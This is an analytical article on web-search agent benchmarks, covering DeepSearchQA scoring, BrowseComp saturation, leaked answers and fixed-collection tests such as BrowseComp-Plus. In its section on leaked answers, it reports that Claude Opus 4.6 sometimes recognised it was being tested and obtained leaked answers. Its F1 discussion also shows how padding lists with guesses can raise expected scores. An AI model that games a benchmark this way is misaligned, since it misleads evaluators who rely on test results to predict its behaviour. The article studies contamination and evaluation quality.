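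Three reviewers then researched each prompt without seeing the annotator's answer. If their answers differed from the annotator's, the team worked out who was wrong, corrected the reference answer where necessary, and dropped the prompt if it was ambiguous. These prompts were checked more thoroughly than SimpleQA's questions, but the paper doesn't report how often the reviewers agreed, how many errors likely remain, or how well people do on the finished benchmark.

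Dates don't prevent all drift. Websites disappear, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, and statistical agencies revise figures for past years. One prompt requires finding countries with a life expectancy of at least 75 in 2023, and its answer could change if the World Bank revised a country's figure from 74.9 to 75.1.

### A chain of filters

One of the paper's examples comes from somebody who wants to move house. The agent has to work through four steps:

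1. From the 2023 Hometrack index of 65 cities, keep those with an average house price below £200,000.
2. Of these, keep the five English cities with the highest percentage of green space in Ordnance Survey's 2023 data.
3. Keep the three with the highest percentage of people economically active and in work, according to the national statistics office's survey for 2022.
4. Remove any city that introduced a clean air zone before January 2024.

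The answer has at most three cities, but finding them requires figures for many more. The order matters because steps 2 and 3 rank the cities. If the agent overlooks a cheap, green city in step 1, the sixth-greenest city moves into the top five and may reach the final list, so one omission can both remove a right answer and add a wrong one.

A single mistake does less damage in other prompts. The life expectancy prompt also requires a population of 1 to 2 million and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%. Each country passes or fails these tests independently, so a mistake about one country affects only that country.

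### Three skills

Gupta and colleagues designed the benchmark to test three skills that they think earlier benchmarks neglect. The first is collecting items from many sources, sometimes hundreds, when no single source has the whole list. The second is merging duplicates by recognising when two names refer to the same thing. For example, one prompt asks for the total sales of each games console family, including all its variations.

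The third is deciding when a search is complete. An agent that finds no further items may have found them all, or it may have searched in the wrong places. It has reason to stop only in the first case, but an unsuccessful search looks the same in both. The measles prompt raises this problem on a small scale because it excludes countries with no immunization figure for 2023. If the agent can't find a country's figure, it has to decide whether the World Bank has none or whether the agent itself opened the wrong table.

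Many of the prompts test this third skill less than the paper suggests. In all four examples in its opening table, the answers come from a closed list: US states (twice), Canadian provinces and territories, and eight named consoles. An agent that has checked all 50 states knows it has finished. The paper's introduction has a harder request, to find all semiconductor companies with a low share price relative to earnings and a presence in Southeast Asia. No official list of candidates exists, so the agent can never be sure it has considered every company.

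### Four possible outcomes

Each reply gets an F1 score and also falls into one of four classes. The paper's example of a list spoiled by an extra item is a list of the planets that includes Pluto. Extending that example gives all four classes:

| Reply | Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eight planets | Fully correct | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The eight planets and Pluto | Correct with extraneous answers | 89% | 100% | 94% |
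| Seven planets, without Neptune | Partially correct | 100% | 88% | 93% |
| Pluto and Ceres | Fully incorrect | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The strict success rate counts only the first row, so a reply that adds Pluto scores zero on that measure and loses six points of F1. A list with seven planets and Pluto would also be "partially correct", so this class includes both lists that are only missing answers and lists that also contain wrong ones.

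Gupta and colleagues call the second class hedging, and say that F1 strictly penalises agents that pad their lists with guesses. It does penalise wild guesses, but adding plausible ones can raise the expected score. Suppose an agent has found eight of ten correct items and no wrong ones, for an F1 of 89%. A ninth item raises this to 95% if it is right and lowers it to 84% if it is wrong, so adding it raises the expected F1 if it has more than a 44% chance of being right. In general, the break-even chance is half the list's current F1. An agent with a poor list therefore gains from including quite doubtful items, although a user might prefer it to leave them out.

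### Results at launch

Kaggle ran the evaluation, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model judge. These are seven of the ten systems in the paper's table. The "partially correct" column is what remains after subtracting the other three classes from the total.

| System | F1 | Fully correct | Extraneous answers | Partially correct | Fully incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 81.9% | 66.1% | 10.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% |
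| GPT-5 Pro | 79.0% | 65.2% | 8.1% | 12.6% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.9% | 56.6% | 9.9% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5 | 73.2% | 59.4% | 6.6% | 14.1% | 19.9% |
| o3 Deep Research | 66.5% | 44.2% | 11.7% | 23.9% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0% | 25.9% | 5.9% | 22.9% | 45.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 40.2% | 24.0% | 4.2% | 21.2% | 50.7% |

The leading agent's F1 was 16 points above its strict success rate. Gupta and colleagues call this gap the "last mile problem", and it comes from lists that are nearly complete or slightly too long. GPT-5 gave more perfect answers than Gemini 3 Pro but had a lower F1, because more of its answers were also entirely wrong.

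Claude 4.5 Opus has the lowest rate of extraneous answers, but a reply counts towards that rate only if it also includes every correct item, and few of Claude's did. Among replies that had every correct item, 21% of o3 Deep Research's also had extras, compared with 15% of Claude's, 13% of the Gemini agent's and 10% of GPT-5's. Claude's low overall rate therefore doesn't show that it was better at excluding wrong items.

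The top two systems are statistically tied on fully correct answers, since each figure has a margin of error of about three points. Google's agent has a clearer lead on F1, but that lead may depend on prompts missing from its score. The agent's percentages fit a total of 864 prompts instead of the full 900, while GPT-5 Pro's fit 899. The paper doesn't explain why the totals differ. If the agent failed to answer the other 36 prompts and they counted as zero, its F1 would be 78.6%, just below GPT-5 Pro's 78.9%.

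### Why eight attempts are not one good answer

Gupta and colleagues also report that Google's agent gets 67.2% of answers fully correct with one attempt, 74.5% with two, 81.7% with four and 85.7% with eight. Haas and Basu Mallick (2025), in *Build with Gemini Deep Research*, explain that this test used only 200 of the prompts, so the one-attempt score differs slightly from the main result.

The 85.7% is the share of prompts for which at least one of the eight answers was right. Identifying that answer requires the reference list, which a user doesn't have. A user who picked one of the eight lists at random would get a perfect answer only 67% of the time. Choosing the most common list might do better, but this test doesn't measure by how much.

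As on WideSearch, the agent's failures are concentrated on certain prompts. A second attempt solved only about 22% of the prompts on which the first had failed, and 14% of all prompts remained unsolved after eight attempts. If every attempt had an independent 67% chance of success, two attempts would solve 89% of the prompts and eight would solve practically all of them.

### Three published failures

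The paper describes three failures by the two leading systems. In the first, Google's agent had to find which non-Mediterranean EU country moved the least freight in 2022, among those that used all five of air, sea, inland waterway, rail and road. It found the qualifying countries but couldn't find all the tonnages, so it estimated them and ranked the countries incorrectly.

The second prompt asked which major US airports rose in the punctuality rankings between 2023 and 2024 and had an on-time rate within a certain range. GPT-5 Pro found an official spreadsheet that apparently had all the figures, replied that it couldn't open Excel files, and stopped. Google's agent found the same data, kept looking elsewhere, and got part of the answer.

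In the third, GPT-5 Pro had to list the botanists whose papers are in a particular section of Oxford's Sherardian Library, leaving out those who had been Sherardian Professor of Botany. It found the botanists but didn't remove the professors correctly.

Gupta and colleagues label the third case a failure of the stopping criterion. That label seems wrong, because the agent had the complete list and made its mistake when applying the last filter. The airport case is closer to stopping too early, but the immediate cause was a missing tool. None of the three cases clearly shows an agent misjudging whether there were more items to find.

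The scores can't show how common such misjudgments are either, because they depend only on the final list. An agent may omit a country because it stopped searching, misread a figure or applied a filter wrongly. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that without a record of the search they can't tell sound reasoning from a lucky guess, and suggest collecting such records in future versions.

### How much the tools matter

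The launch table includes both Google's agent, a finished research product, and general models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus. According to Haas and Basu Mallick, the agent uses Gemini 3 Pro for reasoning, has additional training in search, and can navigate deep into websites for specific data. The paper doesn't list the tools Kaggle gave the general models, but GPT-5 Pro's trouble with the spreadsheet shows that at least one lacked something it needed.

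Gupta and colleagues conclude that research agents do better than the corresponding models on their own, but the evidence is a single comparison. Gemini 3 Pro was fully correct on 57% of the prompts by itself and 66% inside Google's agent. GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro also all beat o3 Deep Research, which is a research agent, so an older model with a good set-up can lose to a newer one with a simpler set-up.

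The paper also infers from the low scores that research requires a minimum level of reasoning ability, below which performance collapses, and gives Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small, cheap model, as its example. But Claude 4.5 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, scored even lower, which suggests that something other than reasoning limited its score.

The FACTS Search test, which gave all models the same search engine, supports this. Claude 4.5 Opus finished 11 points behind Gemini 3 Pro on that test and 37 points behind on DeepSearchQA. The two tests use different questions, but that seems unlikely to explain why the gap is more than three times as large on DeepSearchQA.

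Two months after the launch, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported an F1 of 91.3%, which is 51 points above the older model's score in Google's paper. Anthropic had given the new model:

- tools for searching the web and opening pages;
- the ability to write code that runs those tools and processes the results;
- automatic summaries of its earlier work whenever its input grew too long;
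- up to 10 million tokens per question, at the highest reasoning setting.

With one agent directing others, the score rose to 92.5%. The tools don't account for the whole gain, because Opus 4.6 was also a better model than Opus 4.5. Anthropic found that it scored about 20 points higher on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard searches for short answers, when both models used the same average number of tokens. If the better model added about as many points on DeepSearchQA, the set-up would explain more than half of the 51-point gain. This is only a rough guess, because nobody seems to have published a run of both models on DeepSearchQA with identical tools.

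Anthropic's own chart has the opposite bias, because it compares Claude using Anthropic's tools with Kaggle's runs of the Gemini and GPT models. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) objects more generally that tests of research agents often don't separate the quality of the agent from that of its search engine. DeepSearchQA scores are best read as results for whole systems, and ranking the models inside them requires a test that gives every model the same tools.

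Google's roles at launch are also a reason for some caution, since it wrote the prompts, supplied the judge, owns Kaggle and made the leading agent. Claude's later scores ease one concern by showing that another developer's system can do very well on the prompts.

### Scores in 2026

The next results come from the developers themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, gives scores for three models. Haas and Tadepalli announced a stronger version of Google's agent in *Deep Research Max* (2026), published in April, and LLM Reference's *Gemini Deep Research Max Preview* lists that version's score.

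| Date | System | F1 | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Gemini Deep Research Agent | 81.9% | 66.1% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, several agents | 92.5% | – |
| April 2026 | Gemini Deep Research Max | 93.3% (probably F1) | – |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 94.2% | 87.0% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 94.4% | 86.9% |

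LLM Reference points out that Google didn't name the measure behind the 93.3% in its chart. It is probably F1, the benchmark's main score. Google's headline figure in its December launch post was the strict success rate, 66.1%. Comparing the two figures would suggest an improvement of 27 points, but F1 probably rose by about 11.

The newer Claude models reached these scores with a limit of one million tokens per question, a tenth of what Opus 4.6 could use in February. They also include incorrect items less often. Of Mythos 5's replies that had every correct item, about 4% also had incorrect ones, compared with 13% for Google's agent at launch.

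Other systems still have room to improve. In June, LLM Stats listed only six models, and the best open-weight one, Kimi K2.6, ranked fourth at 83.0%. LLM Stats lists the same score for Opus 4.8 as Anthropic does, so it doesn't independently confirm that score.

### How close the benchmark is to saturation

DeepSearchQA is saturated, or very nearly so, for the best systems. The five best 2026 results in the table range from 92.5% to 94.4%. Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index is 0.92 for these scores, which is "very high". Even with all 900 prompts counted, the gap between first and fifth place is only 1.6 standard errors, so the verdict here doesn't depend on their square-root rule for the number of questions. A paired comparison might detect a difference, but the set-ups vary so much that it would be hard to attribute the difference to the models.

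The strict success rate appears to leave more room for improvement. Mythos 5 failed to give a fully correct answer on 13% of the prompts. It missed some of the correct items on about 6%, added extra items to a complete answer on 4% and got nothing right on 3%. How much a better system could gain depends on how many of the reference answers are wrong. If one prompt in 20 had a faulty reference, only about eight of the 13 percentage points would be real mistakes. Rechecking the prompts that all the leading systems fail would be an easy way to find out.

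High scores could also be partly due to contamination, because the prompts and answers are on the open web, where a search agent might find them. The appendix to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) lists websites that Anthropic blocked during Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp, but has no such list for DeepSearchQA. This doesn't show that any agent found the answers. Searching the agents' records for visits to pages about the benchmark would help check whether any did.

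Anthropic still included DeepSearchQA in that July document. By September, the search section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 had only two tests, Humanity's Last Exam and DRACO. DRACO is a set of 100 research tasks that a model judge grades against expert-written checklists.

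## BrowseComp: hard searches with short answers

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 1,266 questions. Each has one short answer, such as a name or a year, rather than a list like those DeepSearchQA asks for. The questions are hard because their writers started from the answer and worked backwards. By September 2026 the best models answered more than 90% of them correctly, and some of the answers had leaked onto pages that models can reach while searching.

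### Building a question backwards

To write a BrowseComp question, an author picks a fact, collects inconspicuous details about it, and describes it using only those details. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which introduces a newer benchmark of the same type, quotes part of a typical BrowseComp question. The question asks for the name of a learning institution that held a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003. The author needed only the institution's own history to write these two clues, but thousands of schools and colleges fit them, and neither clue includes a name to search for.

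One of LiveBrowseComp's own questions shows the whole chain. The answer is WorkTime, a program that monitors employees, and the question describes it like this:

| Clue in the question | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| The product's name comes from a measure of labour | Working time |
| An agency whose acronym is also a question word published a report on that measure | The World Health Organization (WHO) |
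| The report came out about three years before a total solar eclipse in North America | The eclipse of April 2024, so a report from 2021 |
| The Canadian developer's name includes a word for a bird that builds a home | NesterSoft |
| The product has a security flaw | The public record of the flaw |

BrowseComp answers take a few minutes to confirm but are hard to find, because the searcher has to decide which clue to start with and most searches based on a single clue fail.

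However, it is easier to confirm that an answer fits than to confirm that no other answer does. A question writer who starts from the answer knows one institution that matches the clues, but ruling out all the others could take as long as the search. In LiveBrowseComp, several models propose rival answers, and people check whether any of those answers meets every condition.

BrowseComp's questions are far from natural, since a person trying to identify a program would rarely know the date of a related report but not the program's name. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) fairly describes BrowseComp as a test of persistence and creativity in finding obscure facts.

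### Hours of searching, a few pages of evidence

To compare BrowseComp with its own benchmark, LiveBrowseComp recruited people who had not written any of its questions. They could use only web search and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried. LiveBrowseComp also used BrowseComp to screen its question writers, who had to solve only two questions out of ten to qualify.

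WideSearch questions take people about as long, 2.33 hours on average, but people use many of the pages they open, because each supplies some cells of the table they are filling in. Someone working on a BrowseComp question may open just as many pages and discard nearly all of them. The WorkTime answer, for example, rests on about four pages, however long it takes to find them. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) identified 232 BrowseComp questions, or 18% of the total, whose answers English Wikipedia can fully support.

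Errors also matter more on a broad question, where one wrong fact can spoil the whole answer and each extra fact required makes success less likely. In a search for one obscure fact, most errors only delay the agent, because it can drop a wrong lead and try another. If each new lead independently has a 10% chance of being the right one, and the agent recognises the answer when it sees it, the chance of success after n leads is 1 − 0.9^n, which is 65% after ten leads and 88% after twenty.

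This model is too optimistic. Some questions have no promising lead, so extra attempts don't help, and agents don't always recognise useful evidence. LiveBrowseComp examined searches by four AI models and found that, after retrieving a document that supported the answer, the models used that evidence within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

A high BrowseComp score is weak evidence that a model can compile a complete list or combine dozens of facts. A model that solves nine out of ten questions may still leave out half the rows when asked to compile a large table.

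### From half the questions to nine in ten

OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent released shortly before the benchmark, solved about half of the questions. The table shows how scores have changed since. The two earliest scores come from Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, the latest from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the others from a list kept by Steel.dev, which sells browser tools for agents. Most are the developers' own figures.

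| Reported | Model or system | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| By November 2025 | OpenAI Deep Research | 51.5% |
| By November 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 68.9% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 77.9% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 90.1% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 91.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% |

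The best score rose by 12 points between December 2025 and April 2026, but by only 1.4 points over the next five months. The models released in November 2026 seem to have no published scores. Anthropic had already left BrowseComp out of its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1.

BrowseComp no longer separates the best models. The last five rows of the table span 1.4 points, or about 18 questions. Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index for these scores is 0.96, which is "very high". Even with all 1,266 questions counted, the gap is only 1.2 standard errors. In an outside test in August 2026, OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many models, measured Claude Opus 5 at 89.0% in its best configuration (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 91.3%). That interval includes four of the five scores. Its width suggests that OpenRouter ran about 600 questions, so a full run would be somewhat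 more precise.

The benchmark can still separate weaker systems, but the set-up affects their scores as much as the model does. LiveBrowseComp describes running 11 models with the same tools, a limit of 250 steps, and no method for summarising or clearing earlier work when the input grew long. Several of its scores are much lower than those in Steel.dev's list:

| Model | Score in Steel.dev's list | Score in LiveBrowseComp |
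|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83.4% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.7% | 72.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 79.3% | 68.0% |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 77.3% |

Seed 2.0 is last in one column and first in the other. Its two scores match exactly, which would be surprising if they came from separate runs, so LiveBrowseComp may have taken that score from the developer. If so, the comparison is unfair to the other four.

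Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, is a cleaner example. Steel.dev lists it at 78.6% when it discards its earlier history and 69.0% when it condenses that history with a simple method, a difference of nearly ten points with no change to the model. AREX-2, a model with only 27 billion parameters, reached 84.0% in September 2026 with a set-up that allows up to 1,500 turns per question. Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model in general, scored 84.3%. On this test, training a small model specifically for long searches can evidently compensate for much lower general ability.

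### Longer runs and teams of agents

Anthropic tested the effect of longer runs by varying how many tokens a model could use before it had to answer. Claude Opus 4.6 used far less than the limit on most questions, but raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens meaningfully improved its accuracy by helping with the hardest ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, gained nothing from a higher limit, since more searching helps only if a model can keep finding new leads.

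Several agents working together raised the scores further. The figures below come from Anthropic, R&D World (2026) and Steel.dev:

| Model | One agent | Several agents | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.0% | 82.1% | 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 4.2 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | 92.2% | 1.8 |
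| Claude Opus 5 | 90.5% | 93.6% | 3.1 |

The gains aren't directly comparable because the teams worked differently. For Opus 4.6, the lead agent had no search tools and could only assign tasks to other agents. For Opus 5, Anthropic used ten agents that could all see the full question, search and message one another. Each was limited to 1 million tokens, so the team had the same total limit as a single agent allowed 10 million. The team's higher score therefore didn't come from a higher total limit, although the team cost more per question.

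The ten agents were also 5.9 times faster than the single agent. Five agents were already 5.6 times faster, so doubling the number of agents saved little time. Anthropic calculated these speeds from token counts and tool running time, to exclude delays from busy servers. Opus 5's scores in this experiment come from a pre-release version, and Anthropic recommends using them only to compare set-ups.

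These results fit the earlier calculation about leads, since ten agents can follow ten leads at once and only one has to succeed. On WideSearch, by contrast, using several agents improved the cell scores at launch but hardly changed the share of perfect tables, because every agent's part had to be right for a table to be perfect.

A score of 93.6% leaves 81 questions unsolved. If about 3% of BrowseComp's reference answers were wrong, as OpenAI estimated for SimpleQA, those errors could account for up to 38 of the 81. BrowseComp's error rate could be higher or lower.

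### Answers that agents can find

Search agents taking BrowseComp use the same web where people discuss it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that answers leak through academic papers, blog posts and issue pages on GitHub, a code-sharing site. An agent searching for a question's clues may accidentally find a page with the leaked answer.

Agents can also leave traces that other agents find. According to a passage from Anthropic's account quoted on the forum Tildes, some online shops automatically create a lasting web page for each search query they receive, even if they sell nothing that matches. A later agent may then come across a page that shows what an earlier agent was looking for.

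Anthropic also reports that in a few runs Opus 4.6 recognised the test and obtained its answers.

In March 2026, Anthropic rechecked its published results with an improved method for detecting such cases. For the multi-agent version of Opus 4.6, Anthropic flagged 11 answers, blocked the leaked sources and reran those questions. The model still solved eight of the 11, so its score fell by three questions, from 86.81% to 86.57%. For the single-agent version, Anthropic found three more cases and marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

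The two approaches can give quite different results. If Anthropic had marked all 11 multi-agent answers wrong, the score would have fallen by 0.87 points instead of 0.24. The rerun is fairer, because finding a leaked answer doesn't show that the model couldn't have solved the question without it. Marking answers wrong takes less compute, and Anthropic used that method again in its multi-agent tests of Opus 5.

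Anthropic made the same kind of correction for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Correcting nine more flagged cases lowered its single-agent score from 74.72% to 74.01%, and correcting 11 lowered its multi-agent score from 82.62% to 82.07%. The multi-agent drop corresponds to seven questions. If Anthropic reran the flagged questions as it did for Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 solved only four of the 11 without the leaks, so leaks may help weaker models more.

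### Answers that models remember

Leaked answers can also end up in training data. LiveBrowseComp tested models closed-book and counted a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 20.4% of the BrowseComp questions this way, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5%.

LiveBrowseComp attributes such results mainly to broad knowledge. That is hard to accept for MiniMax M2.5, because it was the smallest of six models in one comparison yet outscored the other five, which scored between 20% and 26%. Leaked questions or answers in its training data would be a simpler explanation, although there is no direct evidence for it.

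In another experiment, LiveBrowseComp let the same six models search a fixed collection, BrowseComp-Plus, after removing every document that supported the answer. The models solved an average of 6.2% of questions, compared with 26.1% without searching. LiveBrowseComp argues that agents mostly use search to confirm what they already suspect, and do badly when they find no confirmation. It also found that more than half of the agents' queries were based on ideas that first appeared in their own reasoning.

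Both findings can be read more favourably. The collection still contained misleading documents, and users may want an agent to be cautious enough to give up a remembered answer when it finds no support for it. Guessing a candidate and then checking it is a sensible way to solve a question built backwards from its answer. The closed-book scores are stronger evidence that part of a BrowseComp score reflects memory.

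### How much the leaks matter

The correction to Opus 4.6's score was about a quarter of the standard error, which is about one percentage point for a score of 86.6% on 1,266 questions. A correction that small would not change the conclusion of a comparison with a model that scored 75%. *EvoBrowseComp* cites Anthropic's findings as confirmation that contamination has compromised BrowseComp, but that claim is too strong for comparisons between models whose scores are this far apart.

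That view is reasonable for the highest scores, because the five best single-agent scores span about 18 questions, and 11 undetected leaks could move a model from fifth place to third. The corrections also understate the total effect of leaks, because the single-agent corrections cover only cases that Anthropic's first check missed.

Outsiders can rarely check for leaks, because detecting one requires the full record of what the agent read, which usually only the tester has. If two developers search their records with different care, their scores won't be comparable. Anthropic's first detection method missed cases, and its improved one may have missed others.

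Any public test on the live web has the same problem, and it tends to get worse as more papers and discussions about a popular benchmark appear and agents get better at finding them. A model that can recognise a test is also a concern, because developers use tests to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use.

### Blocking pages and replacing questions

Testers can block websites known to contain answers, search the agents' records for leaks, and rerun the affected questions. This is practical for developers, but a blocklist covers only pages already found. Keeping the questions private helps less than it does for closed-book tests, because an agent reveals the clues to outside websites whenever it searches.

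LiveBrowseComp addresses this problem with new questions about recent events. Each of its 335 questions must depend on a fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The facts come from six regularly updated sources, including databases of films, sports matches, earthquakes and software flaws, and the project leaves out widely covered events. It also drops a question if any of three people solves it within 30 minutes, or if older pages are enough to answer it.

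No model answered more than 2% of these questions closed-book. With search, the 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, 14 to 36 points lower than their BrowseComp scores. People did about equally well on both benchmarks (31% and 30%), so the new questions are probably not much harder to research. Part of the drop could still come from differences in the test set-up, if the models' developers measured some of the BrowseComp scores themselves.

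LiveBrowseComp also reports that the models' ranking on BrowseComp correlates more strongly with their ranking on a Chinese version (rank correlation 0.87) than with their ranking on the new questions (0.74). With only 11 models, that difference could easily be due to chance.

The filter for recent facts isn't perfect. In the WorkTime example, the recent fact is presumably the security flaw, but the product is much older, and the clues about its name and Canadian developer seem enough to identify it. New questions also go out of date quickly. LiveBrowseComp appeared in May 2026, and Anthropic gives May 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Claude Opus 5, which came out in July. Opus 5 may therefore have learned some of the benchmark's recent facts in training.

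Replacing the questions every few months would solve this, but LiveBrowseComp needs several people to write and check each one. *EvoBrowseComp* automates the work with software that follows links on the live web and generates questions from what it finds. It has 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese so far. Automation makes frequent updates much easier, but the questions need careful checks for wrong or multiple answers. Scores from different editions are comparable only if the editions are equally hard, which testers could check by running the same few models on both.

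## Fixed collections: telling failed search from failed synthesis

New questions make leaked answers less of a problem, but a wrong answer on the live web still doesn't show whether the agent failed at search or at synthesis, which means reading the evidence and combining it into an answer. Suppose an agent names the wrong college in reply to a BrowseComp question. If it never found a page about the right college, its search failed. If it read such a page but confused two dates, its search worked and its synthesis failed. Both errors get the same score, although they need different remedies.

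A record of the search helps only if the tester knows which pages hold the evidence, and on the live web nobody has a complete list. Pages also change, and commercial search services don't reveal how they rank results. The same agent can score differently a month later because the service has changed.

A fixed collection removes most of this uncertainty. Every agent searches the same stored documents, and people have marked the ones that hold evidence for each question. Researchers can then swap the search engine and keep everything else the same, or skip the search and give the model the marked documents, as in MoNaCo's oracle experiment. They can also check whether the agent retrieved the evidence for each question it got wrong.

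### Building BrowseComp-Plus

*BrowseComp-Plus* keeps 830 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions and adds a collection of 100,195 web documents. To find the evidence, its makers gave OpenAI's o3 each question together with its answer, and had it search the web for pages that support each clue. They lost about a third of the questions on the way:

| Reason for dropping questions | Dropped | Left |
|---|---|---|
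| o3 gave no usable evidence | 124 | 1,142 |
| At least one page could not be downloaded | 137 | 1,005 |
| The question failed the human check, usually for lack of evidence | 175 | 830 |

Fourteen university students spent more than 400 hours on the human check. They marked the passage that supports each clue, and when evidence was missing they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up on a question. On average, a question has 6.1 evidence documents. About three of these are "gold" documents, which contain the answer, though not always explicitly. For example, if a question asks how many papers someone has published, a page that lists them is a gold document.

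A collection containing only evidence documents would be too easy to search, so GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, and the team downloaded up to 100 Google results for each. This produced about 76 misleading documents per question, on much the same subjects as the clues. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) describes a question asking how old a woman's mother was when she gave birth to her. A gold document states the mother's age. An evidence document mentions that a CEO's sister co-founded a streaming service, which helps identify the CEO in the question. A misleading document contains the right number in a different context.

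### Changing only the search engine

BrowseComp-Plus gave each model a search tool that returns five results and shows the first 512 tokens of each. It tested the same models with two search engines: BM25, the keyword method from the MoNaCo experiments, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which turns queries and documents into lists of numbers and matches them by meaning.

| Model | Correct, BM25 | Correct, Qwen3 | Searches, BM25 | Searches, Qwen3 |
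|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 23.2 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 25.9 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 10.4 | 8.7 |

Every model in the table answered more questions correctly with Qwen3 than with BM25, and made fewer searches. GPT-5 retrieved 79% of the evidence documents with Qwen3 and 62% with BM25. The ranking also changed, with Gemini 2.5 Pro third of these five with BM25 and last with Qwen3. On the live web, equally good models could show gaps of this size if their developers used different search services.

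The table is not a fair test of keyword search in general. Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, cite later work in which a well-configured BM25 that returned more results per search supported strong agents on the same benchmark. How an agent opens pages also matters. With Qwen3, GPT-4.1's score rose from 35.4% to 43.6% when it could read whole documents instead of only their first 512 tokens. Wang and colleagues tested Alibaba's agent on HotpotQA, MuSiQue and BrowseComp-Plus, and let it filter pages by title or date and open single sections. Across the three benchmarks, accuracy rose by only 0.7 to 3.1 points over the best conventional set-up, but the agent used 21% to 51% fewer tokens.

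### Giving models the evidence

When GPT-4.1 was given all the marked documents for each question, it answered 93.5% correctly. Qwen3-32B, a much smaller open-weight model, answered 83.3% correctly, compared with 10.4% when it had to search. GPT-4.1 led Qwen3-32B by 25 points with the better search engine and by 10 points with the evidence supplied, so most of the gap came from how well they searched. The evidence for a BrowseComp question fills only a few pages. On MoNaCo, where the evidence can fill hundreds of pages, GPT-4o's F1 was only 58.7% even with all of it supplied.

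A similar result holds for a much newer model. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues took 423 questions from four benchmarks, including 80 from BrowseComp-Plus and 71 from DeepSearchQA, and moved them to ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million documents that NVIDIA assembled for training language models. GPT-6.1 Sol got 34 of the questions wrong when it searched this collection. When it was given the evidence, it got 32 of those 34 right.

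Of the 34 errors, the 32 that were corrected may not all have been failed searches. Supplying the evidence also removes distracting documents and shows the model which pages matter, so it can correct reading errors too, as Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues acknowledge. The count also covers only questions the model had missed, and a second attempt without the supplied evidence might have corrected some of them.

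### Sorting the wrong answers

Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six open-weight agents on all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions with the same search engine. They counted a wrong answer as a failed search if no gold document appeared in any of the agent's search results, and as a failure to use the evidence if at least one did.

Failed searches made up 52% to 64% of the errors for five agents and 48% for the sixth, Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had nearly the same accuracy, 69.2% and 68.6%, but Kimi more often failed to use evidence it had found, while DeepSeek more often failed to find it. Accuracy scores alone would not show that their developers would need to work on different problems.

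On the 366 questions where some agents retrieved a gold document and others didn't, those that did were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. Searching longer made little difference. GLM 5.1, the most accurate agent at 74.1%, ran a median of 14 searches, and gpt-oss-120b, the least accurate at 38.0%, ran 33. Agents mostly found useful documents early or not at all, and those that had found nothing kept searching. Long searches were therefore often a sign of failure, although developers sometimes present the number of searches as evidence of thoroughness.

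The percentages make the two kinds of failure look more distinct than they are. Liu and Zhu count a gold document as retrieved once it appears in the search results, which show the agent only the first 512 tokens. For about 13% of the questions, the answer appears after that point in every gold document. If the agent opens none of these documents, it never sees the answer, but its error still counts as a failure to use evidence.

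Their suggestion that better formatting would correct up to a fifth of some agents' wrong answers seems too hopeful. They count a wrong answer as a formatting error if its wording is close enough to the reference, and by their measure "1997" and "1998" are 75% alike, which is close enough.

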